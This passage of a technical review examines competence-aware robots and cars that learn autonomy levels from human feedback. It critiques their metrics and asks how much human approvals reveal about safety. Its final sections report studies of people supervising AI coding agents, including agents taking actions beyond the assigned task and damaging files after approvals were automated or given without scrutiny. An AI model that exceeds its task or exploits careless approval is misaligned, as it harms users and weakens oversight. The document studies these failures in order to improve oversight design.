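Two drivers are too few to show how much people vary. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems. They kept only 6,206 for their analysis of driver behaviour, after removing those where the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at something like a red light, and those where the context was unclear. Many takeovers in an ordinary log are therefore not objections to what the car is doing. They would be hard to predict without information about where the driver wants to go, so the missing feature would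 be the driver's intention. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study of 14 Cadillac drivers that sorted their reasons for taking over into strategic, manoeuvre and control, which also suggests that a designer shouldn't treat all takeovers alike.

Sometimes the missing feature can be computed from variables the car already has. Wang and Zhou studied looming, which is how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing relative to the distance left. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming was greater than a model of human braking predicted. A car's state might include speed and distance but not looming, which combines them.

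Mistimed signals can produce the same symptom, and adding features won't correct the timing. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to intervene before the assistance system switched off, so a log that records only that moment will show many overrides starting later than they did.

### How the robot searches for a feature

Basich and colleagues call their remedy iterative state space refinement. A robot's sensors usually supply more information than its planner uses. The group calls the features in the planning model active and the rest inactive, and the algorithm looks for an inactive feature that would explain the person's signals. One pass works like this:

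1. For every state and action, look up the probability of each feedback signal. If no signal has a probability above 1 − δ, mark the state as a candidate. The designer chooses δ, the discrimination slack.
2. Calculate how likely the recorded signals would be if the person had one "right" answer and gave it with probability ε, their consistency. Drop the candidate unless this is very unlikely for every possible right answer.
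3. Pick one of the remaining states at random, and split all the feedback records into a training set and a validation set.
4. Use a standard feature-selection method to propose inactive features, or sets of them, that are informative about the signals in that state without duplicating each other.
5. Retrain the feedback model once for each proposal, with the proposed features included.
6. Test the retrained models on the validation set. Accept the best one only if it clearly beats the current model.
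7. Add the accepted features to the planning model and recompute λ and τ from the existing records.

A state is indiscriminate if it meets the condition in step 1 for at least one action. The search uses only feedback the person has already given, so it needs no extra work from them. It also leaves the model of the robot's own actions (T) unchanged, assuming that T is accurate wherever the person would let the robot act alone.

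### Twenty requests at a closed door

Suppose the supervisor's consistency is 0.95, so somebody who is happy for the robot to open a door refuses by mistake at most 5% of the time. Set the slack at 0.1, so that the robot needs a signal with a probability above 90%. The chance of exactly k mistaken refusals in 20 requests is

C(20, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k requests the person refuses. The table compares two records, using the counting formula for the predicted chance of approval:

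| Record | Predicted approval | Probability under a consistent approver | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 refusals in 20 | 55% | about 2 in 10 million | Yes |
| 2 refusals in 20 | 86% | 0.19 | No |

Neither record reaches 90%, so step 1 alone would flag both. Step 2 drops the record with two refusals because a consistent approver would quite often refuse twice by mistake. It keeps the other because nine refusals are far too many to be a consistent approver's mistakes, and a consistent refuser would be even less likely to approve 11 requests by mistake.

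For long records, a designer should calculate the chance of *at least* the recorded number of refusals, because any exact number becomes improbable as the record grows. In this example, doing so raises the probability of 0.19 to 0.26 and leaves the other at about 2 in 10 million.

Now suppose that all nine refusals were at pull doors and all 11 approvals at push doors. Once the robot adds door type to its features, the predicted chance of approval at push doors is 12/13, or 92%, and the predicted chance of refusal at pull doors is 10/11, or 91%. Both exceed 90%, so neither new state is indiscriminate. The robot can request more autonomy at push doors, and it can either plan for help at pull doors or avoid them.

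The group's 2020 workshop version had no test for chance. It required at least 30 visits to a state, so it would have ignored both records. A fixed minimum is easy to implement, but it wastes time in clear cases. For example, the probability of a consistent approver refusing three of six requests is only 0.002.

Rare exceptions take longer to find. If only one closed door in ten is a pull door, this supervisor refuses 14% of requests, or about seven in 50. A supervisor who meant to approve every request would refuse at least seven in 50 with probability 0.012, so the refusals are suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a missing feature. The slack matters even more here, because with a slack of 0.2 the robot needs only 80% confidence. Approvals settle at 86%, so it would not flag the state however many pull doors it met.

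### A slack value that flags nothing

The slack must lie between 1 − ε and 1 − 1/|Σ|, where ε is the consistency and |Σ| is the number of feedback signals. With a consistency of 0.95 and four signals, the range is 0.05 to 0.75. Basich and colleagues report a slack of 0.95 in their 2020 and 2021 experiments, which is above this range.

Taken literally, that value would disable the algorithm. The robot would flag a state only if each of the four signals had a probability of at most 5%, which is impossible because the four probabilities must add up to 100%. Since the robot did find missing features, the group's code probably used 0.95 as the required confidence, meaning a slack of 0.05.

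The top of the official range doesn't work either. Levels l1 and l2 each have only two possible signals, so one signal at each level always has a probability of at least 50%, and a slack above 0.5 would never flag a state because of feedback at these levels.

### Deciding whether a feature has earned its place

To compare the retrained models, the group uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guessing. With two possible signals, it is

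MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of approvals and refusals that the model predicts correctly. FP is the number of refusals it predicts as approvals, and FN is the number of approvals it predicts as refusals. If a supervisor approves 90% of requests, a model that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time, but by the usual convention its MCC is 0.

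Suppose the validation set holds 20 approvals and 20 refusals. A model that uses door colour gets 16 of each right, for an MCC of (256 − 16)/400 = 0.6. A model that uses door type gets 19 of each right, for an MCC of 0.9, so the robot chooses door type.

In the 2021 experiments, the winning candidate needed a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than the current model's. In the journal article, the MCC only had to be positive, but the improvement had to be at least 0.2. Basich and colleagues warn that a stricter rule may reject a feature that matters in only a few states. A lax rule will sometimes admit a feature that did well by luck, especially if the validation set is small and the robot tries many candidates.

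### The campus robot and the TurtleBot

The group tested the method on the simulated campus delivery robot. The robot's model initially included crosswalk traffic and whether doors were open. The simulated supervisor also took into account visibility at crosswalks, the number of pedestrians, the size of doors and whether they opened with a push. The group also added decoy features. Door colour matched door size exactly in one building, and street type matched visibility at all but one crosswalk.

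Over 200 trips between random rooms, the robot added four features: door size, opening mechanism, visibility and time of day. It couldn't detect how many pedestrians were around, so time of day served as a stand-in. By the end, its need for feedback had begun to level off, while a standard CAS without refinement kept needing feedback at the same rate.

Random trips were important for finding the missing crosswalk feature. In the 2020 workshop version, Basich and colleagues also ran the robot between the same two places every time. It crossed only one street, where visibility never changed, and it didn't find the feature. A robot on a fixed delivery route may not need the feature, but it will lack it if the route changes.

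The group also put the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, which took three different routes to the same goal as it learned:

- It started with the shortest route, which led to a pull door, and had to request help.
- After adding door type to its model, it went through a push door instead. But then it tried the nearest door, which was another pull door, because it didn't yet have enough evidence to tell whether the person objected to all pull doors or just to the earlier one. The person refused, and it requested help again.
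- Finally, it took a longer route that used only push doors.

The middle route shows that after the robot adds the right feature, it still needs enough feedback to predict what the person will do for each value of that feature.

### Cautious, conscientious and rushed passengers

The journal article tests the method on simulated passengers with different habits. In the overtaking simulation, there were three:

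- The **cautious** passenger takes over in bad weather, particularly at night, even though the weather doesn't affect the simulated car.
- The **conscientious** passenger takes over if the car stops with somebody behind it, or edges out after keeping them waiting.
- The **rushed** passenger takes over if the car is stuck waiting, stops, or fails to go when it has priority.

The car could sense the weather, the time of day, whether a vehicle was behind it and whether it had been waiting, but its initial model included none of these. By refining this model, it learned the right level of autonomy in all or nearly all the states it visited, for all three passengers, from fewer than 50 signals. In the road-navigation simulation, which used versions of the first two passengers, the car added only features that the passenger used.

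Without refinement, the car often settled on handing over control. That was right for the cautious passenger in snow but wrong in sunshine, and the car's model didn't distinguish the two. Once the car always handed over control, it received no more feedback on its own choices. A missing feature can therefore cut off the data that would reveal it, so the search for missing features should begin before the car stops acting on its own.

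These tests favoured the method because the car could sense every feature in the simulated passengers' rules. In the navigation simulation, the car also had no model of how the added features change along the way. It could respond to a vehicle behind it at an intersection, but when planning its route, it couldn't predict whether one would be there.

### When the search ends

Basich and colleagues prove that the robot eventually has no indiscriminate states if it can sense every feature the person uses, the person is consistent, and every state and action keeps receiving feedback. If the model includes all the person's features, the estimates converge to the true probabilities, and one signal in each case has a probability of at least ε. If a flagged state remains, the model must be missing a feature, which the robot can add. The robot can do this only finitely many times because there are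 finitely many features.

The argument depends on a missing feature always passing validation. But a feature that matters at one door in a thousand barely changes the model's overall MCC, so the robot could reject it every time and leave that state flagged.

The group also remarks that adding a feature never makes a clear state indiscriminate. This is true only because the feature replaces the old state with new ones. Suppose the robot has 18 approvals and no refusals for an action, which gives a predicted approval of 19/20, or 95%. If it then splits the state six ways by weather and time of day, each new state has about three approvals, and predicted approval falls to 4/5, or 80%. Models that generalise across states reduce this effect, but each new feature still leaves less evidence for each state.

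The most demanding condition is that the robot must already sense the feature. Refinement can't find black ice if the sensors can't detect it. If a state stays flagged after every candidate feature has failed, the robot should report it to the designer, since either the sensors are missing something or the person is less consistent than the designer assumed.

Correlated features can also mislead the search. If the robot works only in the building where colour matches size, its data can't show which of the two the supervisor cares about. It may add colour, predict perfectly there, and then make mistakes in a building where colour and size don't match. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that a correlated feature may still help when the robot can't sense the real cause. Time of day was such a feature on the simulated campus, though it would have failed on a holiday.

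Adding every feature at the start would avoid the search but greatly increase the number of states. The overtaking simulation has 50 states, not counting levels. Three yes-or-no features and three kinds of weather would multiply that by 24, to 1,200. The conscientious passenger's rules depend on only two of the yes-or-no features, which would give 200 states.

A designer also has to decide what happens to the autonomy profile when a state splits. Suppose the supervisor allowed the robot to open closed doors under supervision after seeing it open only push doors. If the state splits into push doors and pull doors and both inherit that permission, the robot may try pull doors at a level of autonomy the supervisor never considered for them. It would be safer to copy the permission only to push doors and ask the supervisor again about pull doors.

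### Asking the person what is missing

Recent work on robot learning relies less on inferring the missing feature from refusals. Much of it is about learning what a person wants rather than how much autonomy they will allow, but the missing-feature problem is the same. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that identifies which features its training didn't cover well enough and asks the person about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when they compare options. Both methods start from features the robot already has, so they help more with separating known features than with finding new ones.

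People can also demonstrate a feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a person teaches a robot to avoid a laptop by guiding its arm from above the laptop to somewhere safe. In the paper's own method, the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only that object can explain the correction. This is a good way to handle correlated features. A CAS could do the equivalent by asking about a large door painted the colour of a small one.

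The most direct approach is to let people say what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to edit a robot's features after a person corrects it in everyday language. Unlike iterative state space refinement, which can only add features, FLEX can also broaden or remove them. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronics and remove a feature about a nearby bowl.

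The navigation tests were scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the robot needed to broaden a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and a method that only added features scored 0.59. When it needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and the other method 0.69. Over a series of five corrections to a simulated robot arm, the rival methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. A CAS has some protection against this because it validates each feature on separate data, but it cannot drop a feature that stops being useful.

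Twelve people then typed corrections for the simulated arm, and rated FLEX above the add-only method for task performance and for understanding what they meant. The test didn't include live corrections to a physical robot. FLEX depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A supervisor with unusual habits would still have to provide evidence of those preferences through approvals and refusals.

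## Testing in simulation and on robots

Basich and colleagues tested their competence-aware systems almost entirely in simulation, where they could compare the robot's choices with the rules their simulated people followed. They used several measures, but each can improve even if the robot does its job no better.

### Which states count

Level-optimality is the percentage of states in which the system uses the level equal to its competence. In 2020, Basich and colleagues calculated it over three sets of states:

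- **All states** in the model, including those the robot has never entered.
- **Visited states**, which the robot has entered at least once during the experiment.
- **Reachable states**, which the robot's current policy could lead to on this trip.

Suppose a model has 100 states, of which the robot has visited 40 and can reach 10 with its current policy. If the robot uses the right level of autonomy in 85 of all the states, 36 of the visited ones and all 10 of the reachable ones, its level-optimality is 85% over all states, 90% over visited states and 100% over reachable states. The reachable score can rise because the robot has stopped going near difficult places. That score may be fine for a daily delivery, but it doesn't show how the robot would cope if its usual route were closed. The score over all states is a better guide to new errands, though it gives a state the robot visits once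 a year the same weight as one it visits every hour.

None of the three scores weights mistakes by severity. Asking for help needlessly at a door and crossing a busy street alone each count as one wrong state.

### Costs, predictions and signals

Expected cost is the planner's forecast for a trip, and incurred cost is the average measured over many runs. The forecast can fall just because the planner's estimates have become more optimistic, so incurred cost is the better test. But incurred cost can easily miss rare disasters. If one pass in 1,000 ends in a crash, 100 simulated passes have a 90% chance of containing no crash, and even 1,000 passes have a 37% chance.

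In their 2020 work on missing features, Basich and colleagues also measured the error in predicted cost, which is the percentage by which the average cost over ten trips differed from the forecast. A robot that expects a cost of 12 and incurs 18 has an error of 50%. A standard CAS with missing features kept incurring much higher costs than it predicted, so a persistent gap is a useful warning. A small gap is weaker evidence of success, because a robot that handed every action to a reliable person would also predict its costs almost perfectly.

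The number of human signals is meant to measure how much work the system creates for people. The group argues that training adds no work, because every signal comes from help the robot needed anyway. But the number also stops growing if the robot hands everything over to people, so a designer should also report minutes of human work.

### The campus delivery robot

The simulated campus robot carried packages across streets and through doors. Crosswalks had no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic. Doors were blue, green or red, and the colours meant something different in each building, so the robot had to learn from feedback which doors it could open alone. Basich and colleagues had the robot repeat a single errand in one experiment and gave it a random errand each time in a second. They averaged the results over ten trials.

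| | One fixed errand | Random errands |
|---|---|---|
| Signals needed | about 275 | about 375 |
| Level-optimality over all states, trip 150 | about 90% | about 95% |
| Best result | almost 100% of reachable states, by trip 150 | close to 100% of all states, by trip 450 |

When the robot repeated the same errand, it stopped learning about places it no longer visited. Training on random errands took about 100 more signals but prepared it much better for an errand it hadn't done before.

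For the fixed errand, the group also reported the percentage of actions at each level:

| Level | Trip 0 | Trip 25 | Trip 100 | Trip 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| l1 | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| l2 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| l3 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

After a period in which the robot did half its actions under supervision, requests for approval disappeared and unsupervised actions more than doubled. At the end, the person was still doing the same share of actions manually as at the start.

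The percentages also don't show how much work the person did. The figures for trip 0 could describe a trip of 24 actions, in which the person did three, the robot asked for approval for 11 and the robot did ten unsupervised. The figures for trip 150 could describe a trip of eight actions, with one done by the person, or a trip of 24, with three done by the person. The person's manual work may therefore have fallen by two thirds or stayed the same.

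The results varied little across the ten trials, which suggests that chance had little effect on them. But every trial used the same campus and the same kind of simulated person, so the trials don't show how much the results would vary on another campus or with other kinds of people.

### Driving around Amherst

In the journal article's navigation study, Basich and colleagues first tested a fixed route with a person who was 90% consistent. The car's costs fell substantially within 40 feedback signals. They also compared the CAS with a car that planned using only its model of the road, while a person supervised the whole trip and took over when necessary. Over 100 random routes, the number of signals levelled off for the CAS but kept growing at a steady rate for the other car.

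This baseline is weak because the second car could never gain permission to drive unsupervised, so its signals could never stop. The CAS was also allowed to drive unsupervised on clear roads from the first trip, so some of its advantage may have come from the designer's permissions rather than from learning. A fairer test would include a fixed rule, such as "hand over at busy intersections and drive alone elsewhere", and a learning system with only l0 and l3. Without these comparisons, the study can't separate the benefit of having several levels from the benefit of predicting feedback or planning the route around it. The first delivery and overtaking experiments in 2020 and the journal's main overtaking study had no baseline, and the tests of iterative state space refinement only compared one CAS with another.

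The group also varied the person's consistency between 80%, 90% and 100%. The car reached 100% level-optimality over reachable states in all three cases, but it needed roughly twice as many signals with the 80% person. The 15% threshold for adding l3 may explain much of the difference, because less consistent people override by mistake more often. Under the counting formula, the car would fall below the threshold after five supervised runs with a perfectly consistent person, about eight on average with the 90% person, and about 15 with the 80% person.

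A fourth simulated person started at 60% and improved by ten percentage points after each trip, to represent someone getting to know the car. The car learned about as fast as it did with the 90% and 100% people. This result is less impressive because the person was perfectly consistent from the fifth trip onwards. A real supervisor might need weeks to become that consistent, or might never do so.

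### About a hundred takeovers to learn one manoeuvre

In the journal's overtaking study, the car needed slightly more than 100 signals to use the right level of autonomy in every reachable state. Basich and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the stricter condition for unsupervised driving, which required the estimated chance of an override to be below 5%.

Only overrides counted as signals here, so learning the same thing on a road would take about a hundred takeovers. Each override counts as one signal, however serious the mistake it corrects. The simulated person overrides Stop when the road is visibly clear, and having to do this would be a mild annoyance in real life. They also override Go when the car can't see what is coming, and on a real road that takeover might narrowly prevent a collision.

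*Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) reports that the car reached level-optimality in all reachable states after about 30 trips and 50 feedback signals, and that its expected cost fell from about 25 to 10. The two results don't show which design learns faster, even though the 2020 version looks faster, because that version had different levels and permissions. Over all states, its level-optimality stopped at about 90% because the car had learned to pass entirely unsupervised and no longer received feedback.

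### Why the numbers don't carry over to the road

Level-optimality is easy to calculate in a simulation because the programmer wrote the simulated person's rules. With a real supervisor, nobody knows the true feedback probabilities, so a tester can only estimate the score. The score also measures how well the car agrees with the supervisor, not how well it drives. If the supervisor never objected, a car that drove alone everywhere would score 100%.

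The simulated driving was also very easy. In the navigation study, every manoeuvre at an intersection was certain to succeed, so there were no failed unsupervised turns to count. The planner was given the probability of meeting pedestrians in advance. Apart from location and the car's heading, intersections differed only in whether pedestrians were present, whether the view was blocked, and how many other vehicles there were (zero to four). That made only 20 combinations, so a few dozen signals could teach the system a lot.

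Real people also adjust their feedback to the robot's competence. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Left alone, the robot would succeed 25% of the time for half of the people and 75% for the others. People stepped in earlier with the better robot. When the robots moved in the usual direct way, people corrected the better one with about 14% of its path remaining, compared with 5% for the worse one. The simulated people in the CAS studies follow the same rules however well the car has been driving.

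Wang and colleagues also report that people missed 11.3% of the worse robot's failures and 2.8% of the better robot's, but these figures can't be right as labelled. The worse robot was heading for failure in 75% of its attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those, at least 8% of the attempts they left uncorrected must have been failures, but the reported share is 4.1%. The numbers roughly fit if the labels for these two measures, the share of failures missed and the share of uncorrected attempts that failed, were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the worse robot's failures and 7.1% of the better robot's, which is the direction the researchers originally expected. The same mix-up probably affects their figures for unnecessary corrections (2.0% for the worse robot and 9.8% for the better one).

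### What happened on the prototype car

Basich wrote in 2020 that the group had deployed and tested an initial version on a fully operational autonomous vehicle. In the main 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues also mention integration with a prototype, but list experiments on it with humans as future work. In the journal article, they describe "preliminary internal testing", and the main lesson they draw is the problem of missing features.

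The only data the group published from the car are the correlations for the two safety drivers. The car collected them under supervision or under the driver's control, so they provide no evidence about requests for approval or unsupervised driving. The group did not report how far the car drove, how many signals it received, whether overrides became rarer or whether anything went wrong. The TurtleBot3 that learned to avoid pull doors shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but three routes are too few to show how reliable it is.

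### Tests with real operators in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still simulates the human. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a gate that blocks a robot's risky actions unless a person approves them. The gate blocked every unapproved high-risk request, but a random number generator supplied the approvals, and the paper leaves testing with real human decisions to a future study.

Other groups have tested real operators. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), 12 people controlled a robot with different amounts of automatic help, in 192 trials. Half the trials used conditions outside those the system was built for, and any trial longer than 120 seconds counted as a failure. The new method was compared with three others: no help, a constant 50% share of control, and help based only on the system's confidence about what the person wanted. This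 is a much better set of baselines than the CAS studies had. One flaw is that everyone did the no-help trials first, so practice may have improved the results of the other three methods.

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) avoided this problem by giving each of its 30 operators only one style of assistance. But with only ten people per style, a few unusually skilled operators could change the result. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot, but they couldn't use their logs to compare types of failure.

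None of these studies tested whether a machine could earn higher levels of autonomy from the same person over weeks, which is the main promise of a CAS.

### What a convincing trial would measure

A trial should measure the machine's ability separately from its supervisor's opinion. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) does this by giving a vehicle a separate pass or fail on each of 14 driving skills, such as responding to another vehicle that cuts in. The tested vehicle passed six of the 14.

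*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) had already taken a similar approach to route planning. The robot learns which parts of a camera image are likely to mislead it, uses them to predict several types of navigation failure, and plans routes to avoid those failures. In simulation, it had over 80% fewer failures than a competence-aware planner that learned only from past failures at each location. The group also tested it on a real robot. A person or a separate sensor still had to report failures, and the evaluation counted those failures rather than considering the level of autonomy a person preferred.

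For a CAS, the most important figure is the number of failures at each level, together with the number of actions at that level. The testers need to define failure before they start, for example as a collision, a broken traffic rule or forcing another driver to brake hard. They should record:

- **At l1:** failures after an approval, and refusals of actions that would have been safe.
- **At l2:** failures the person prevented, failures they missed, and overrides that weren't needed. Reviewers could judge the overrides by replaying each situation in a simulator.
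- **At l3:** every failure, using cameras or other independent recordings, since there may be no supervisor to report it.
- **At l0:** failures while the person drives, and whether they were ready when the car handed over.

Raw failure rates would still be misleading, because a CAS uses l3 only in easy places. If it fails once in 1,000 actions at l3 on quiet streets and ten times in 1,000 at l2 at busy intersections, this doesn't mean that supervision makes driving more dangerous. To compare levels fairly, testers could sometimes pick at random among the permitted levels in the same kind of situation.

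The trial should also include several supervisors, since the two safety drivers differed so much, and it should run long enough for the supervisors' habits to change. It should report minutes of attention, waiting time and workload alongside the number of signals. The raw counts should be public so that readers can catch mistakes like the apparent mix-up in the robot-arm study.

Such a trial would be large. It would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 for unsupervised left turns, and those runs would provide little evidence about overtaking.

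## What an approval says about ability

Ruling out a rare failure takes thousands of runs, whereas a CAS collects approvals every day. Those approvals can substitute for the missing failure counts only if the person refuses unsafe actions much more often than safe ones. The framework does not check whether this is true, so if a supervisor trusts the car too much or too little, the car learns the same misjudgement.

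### Two defences of learning from the person

Basich and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that the person may know about risks the robot can't detect, such as black ice, and that the definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off on a performance score.

The point about hidden risks is convincing for refusals. A supervisor who knows about the ice and says no gives the robot information it couldn't have obtained by itself. But a supervisor who hasn't noticed the ice will say yes, so an approval shows only that the person knew of no objection. How strong that evidence is depends on how carefully they looked and whether they could have seen the problem at all. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives the example of a rescue team that sends a robot into a disaster area and supervises it from a safe distance, using only video and telemetry. A supervisor who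 overestimates the robot may push it past its limits. If it then fails unexpectedly, they may stop relying on it even for tasks it can do.

The point about cut-offs is weaker. Basich and colleagues' simulations also used cut-offs, the 15% and 5% override limits that stood in for the person's consent to unsupervised driving. A real supervisor also has to draw a line somewhere, probably without stating it and perhaps in a different place each day. The cost comparison has a threshold too, since with the intersection costs used earlier, supervision beats human control once the person accepts more than 10% of turns. That threshold does have a rationale, because it moves when the cost of an override changes, but it concerns the chance that the person objects. An accident that nobody objects to beforehand affects the calculation only through the car's own model of the road, which may be wrong.

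The group partly bases its definition on human work, where a competent employee knows when to do a task alone, when to ask for help and what kind to ask for. If a manager signs everything a new employee submits, the employee will correctly learn that asking is a formality, but may still be bad at the job.

### Which errors the convergence results tolerate

The proof that a CAS learns the person's true feedback probabilities requires the person's signals to come independently from one fixed distribution, but not to be right about safety. The journal article measures consistency against a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct signal to each situation as the person sees it. "Correct" here means the signal the person intends to give, so someone who approves every request without reading it is perfectly consistent. That person is also consistent under the 2020 definition, which requires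 only that a person rarely gives different answers to identical requests.

| Reason for a misleading signal | Example | Does the car's estimate settle? | Does the signal track ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The person presses the wrong button once in 50 requests | Yes | Yes, with some noise |
| Consistent error | The person always believes the car can see past a truck when it can't | Yes | No |
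| Caution or comfort | The person takes over in snow that doesn't affect the car | Yes | No |
| Changing trust | The person objects less after each uneventful week | Only if the trust settles | It depends on why the trust changed |
| Not looking | The person approves everything | Yes, and quickly | No |

Of these, the framework handles only random error well. Random error slows learning and raises the override rate, but the supervisor's answers still separate good actions from bad ones. Consistent error, caution and inattention all satisfy the proof's conditions, so the car converges on a level of autonomy that suits the supervisor but may be wrong for the road.

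Comfort can make a passenger more or less likely to approve what the car does. The simulated conscientious passenger takes over from a car that is waiting safely, while a passenger who is late for a train might approve a pass they would usually refuse.

When people's trust in the system changes, so does the distribution of their feedback, which is required to stay fixed. Even if their feedback does settle in time, as Basich and colleagues expect, people could easily settle on approving something unsafe. A car with a one in 1,000 chance of crashing on each pass has a 61% chance of completing 500 passes without a crash, which is long enough for many supervisors to relax.

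### Ten careless approvals and one careful one

Bayes' rule gives the value of an approval. Suppose a car wants to pass parked trucks on a particular street, and the manoeuvre there is either safe or unsafe. Before anybody answers, the chance that it is safe is 80%, which means odds of 4 to 1. Each approval multiplies the odds by

P(approval | safe) / P(approval | unsafe)

A careless approver accepts safe actions 98% of the time and unsafe ones 90% of the time. A careful one accepts 98% and 20%.

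| | Odds multiplier | Chance of safety after one approval | After ten independent approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1.09 | 81% | 90% |
| Careful | 4.9 | 95% | over 99.9% |

It would therefore take 19 careless approvals to match the evidence from one careful approval. Refusals are more informative than approvals. One refusal from the careless approver lowers the chance of safety from 80% to 44%, and one from the careful approver lowers it to 9%.

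A CAS would let the car drive unsupervised with the careless approver but not with the careful one, even though the careless person's approvals are weaker evidence of safety. If 80% of the manoeuvres the car proposes are safe, the careless approver accepts 96.4% of all proposals and the careful one 82.4%. Of the manoeuvres each accepts, 19% are unsafe for the careless approver and 5% for the careful one. If they override supervised actions at the same rates as they refuse requests, the careless supervisor's override rate is 3.6%, below both cut-offs in the journal article's simulations, and the careful supervisor's is 17.6%, above both.

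The last column of the table also assumes that the ten approvals are independent, but one person's approvals rarely are. Suppose the careful approver accepts an unsafe pass because they have never noticed a side road hidden by a hedge. They will probably accept it tomorrow for the same reason. If their later answers always repeat the first, ten approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the chance that the pass is unsafe stays at about one in 20, rather than the one in 30 million or so calculated by treating the answers as independent. An approval from somebody who has driven the street from the other direction would add much more evidence than a tenth approval from the same person.

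Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. A CAS treats repeated approvals as a stable preference. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, the researchers advise designers against this, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue.

### How many bad actions people approve

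Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less closely because it usually works. To measure it, researchers need to know which requests people should refuse, and ordinary logs don't record this. In two experiments from 2026, the researchers knew which requests should be refused because they had set this themselves. Both experiments involved software agents, which ask for permission much as a car does at l1.

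In the larger one, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the company's coding agent in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the system would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. When the command appeared early in a session, about 17% of testers caught it, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

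These testers closely resemble the careless approver. They accepted about 86% of the dangerous commands, and real users of the same product accept 97% of all prompts. If the testers accepted ordinary prompts at the 97% rate, each approval would multiply the odds that a command is safe by 1.12. After 50 prompts the multiplier falls to about 1.02, so an approval is then almost no evidence of safety.

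People would probably do better in a car than they did in this study. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a passenger who approves a pass risks a head-on collision. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic published the study to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated reviewer, which gave it an interest in the outcome. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 80% assumed for the careful approver.

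Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 everyday actions such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond the task the person had assigned. Yan compared three arrangements:

- **Approving each action:** people accepted 40% of the requests that went beyond the task.
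- **Automated review, with some requests still going to the person:** they accepted 46%.
- **Writing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never"):** they accepted 67%.

An action outside the task isn't necessarily dangerous, so these figures measure something slightly different. They still show better discrimination than the testers achieved. But even if the people approving each action had accepted every action the task required, an approval would have multiplied the odds by only about 2.5.

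The people who wrote rules saw fewer requests than those who approved each action, about 11 compared with 18, but accepted a larger share of the bad ones, so fatigue from too many prompts can't be the whole explanation. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. Perhaps they also assumed that their rules had screened out the worst requests. Yan compared whole designs and didn't isolate a cause.

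The evidence from physical robots is weaker. The robot-arm experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that people miss a larger share of a good robot's failures than of a bad one's, but only after correcting labels in the results that appear to be swapped.

### Acceptance rates in everyday use

Developers of coding agents now have approval data on a scale no robotics group has. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, the company put the figure at 97%. The two numbers may cover different users and versions, so they don't establish a trend.

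A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the commands were fine, a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of them. Anthropic takes the fact that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does. The planted commands are much better evidence, because everybody should have refused them.

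Many users have stopped answering individual prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't reveal what the command would do. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain anything. A car that asks only "May I edge out?" has the same problem, and should at least show the person how much of the oncoming lane it can see.

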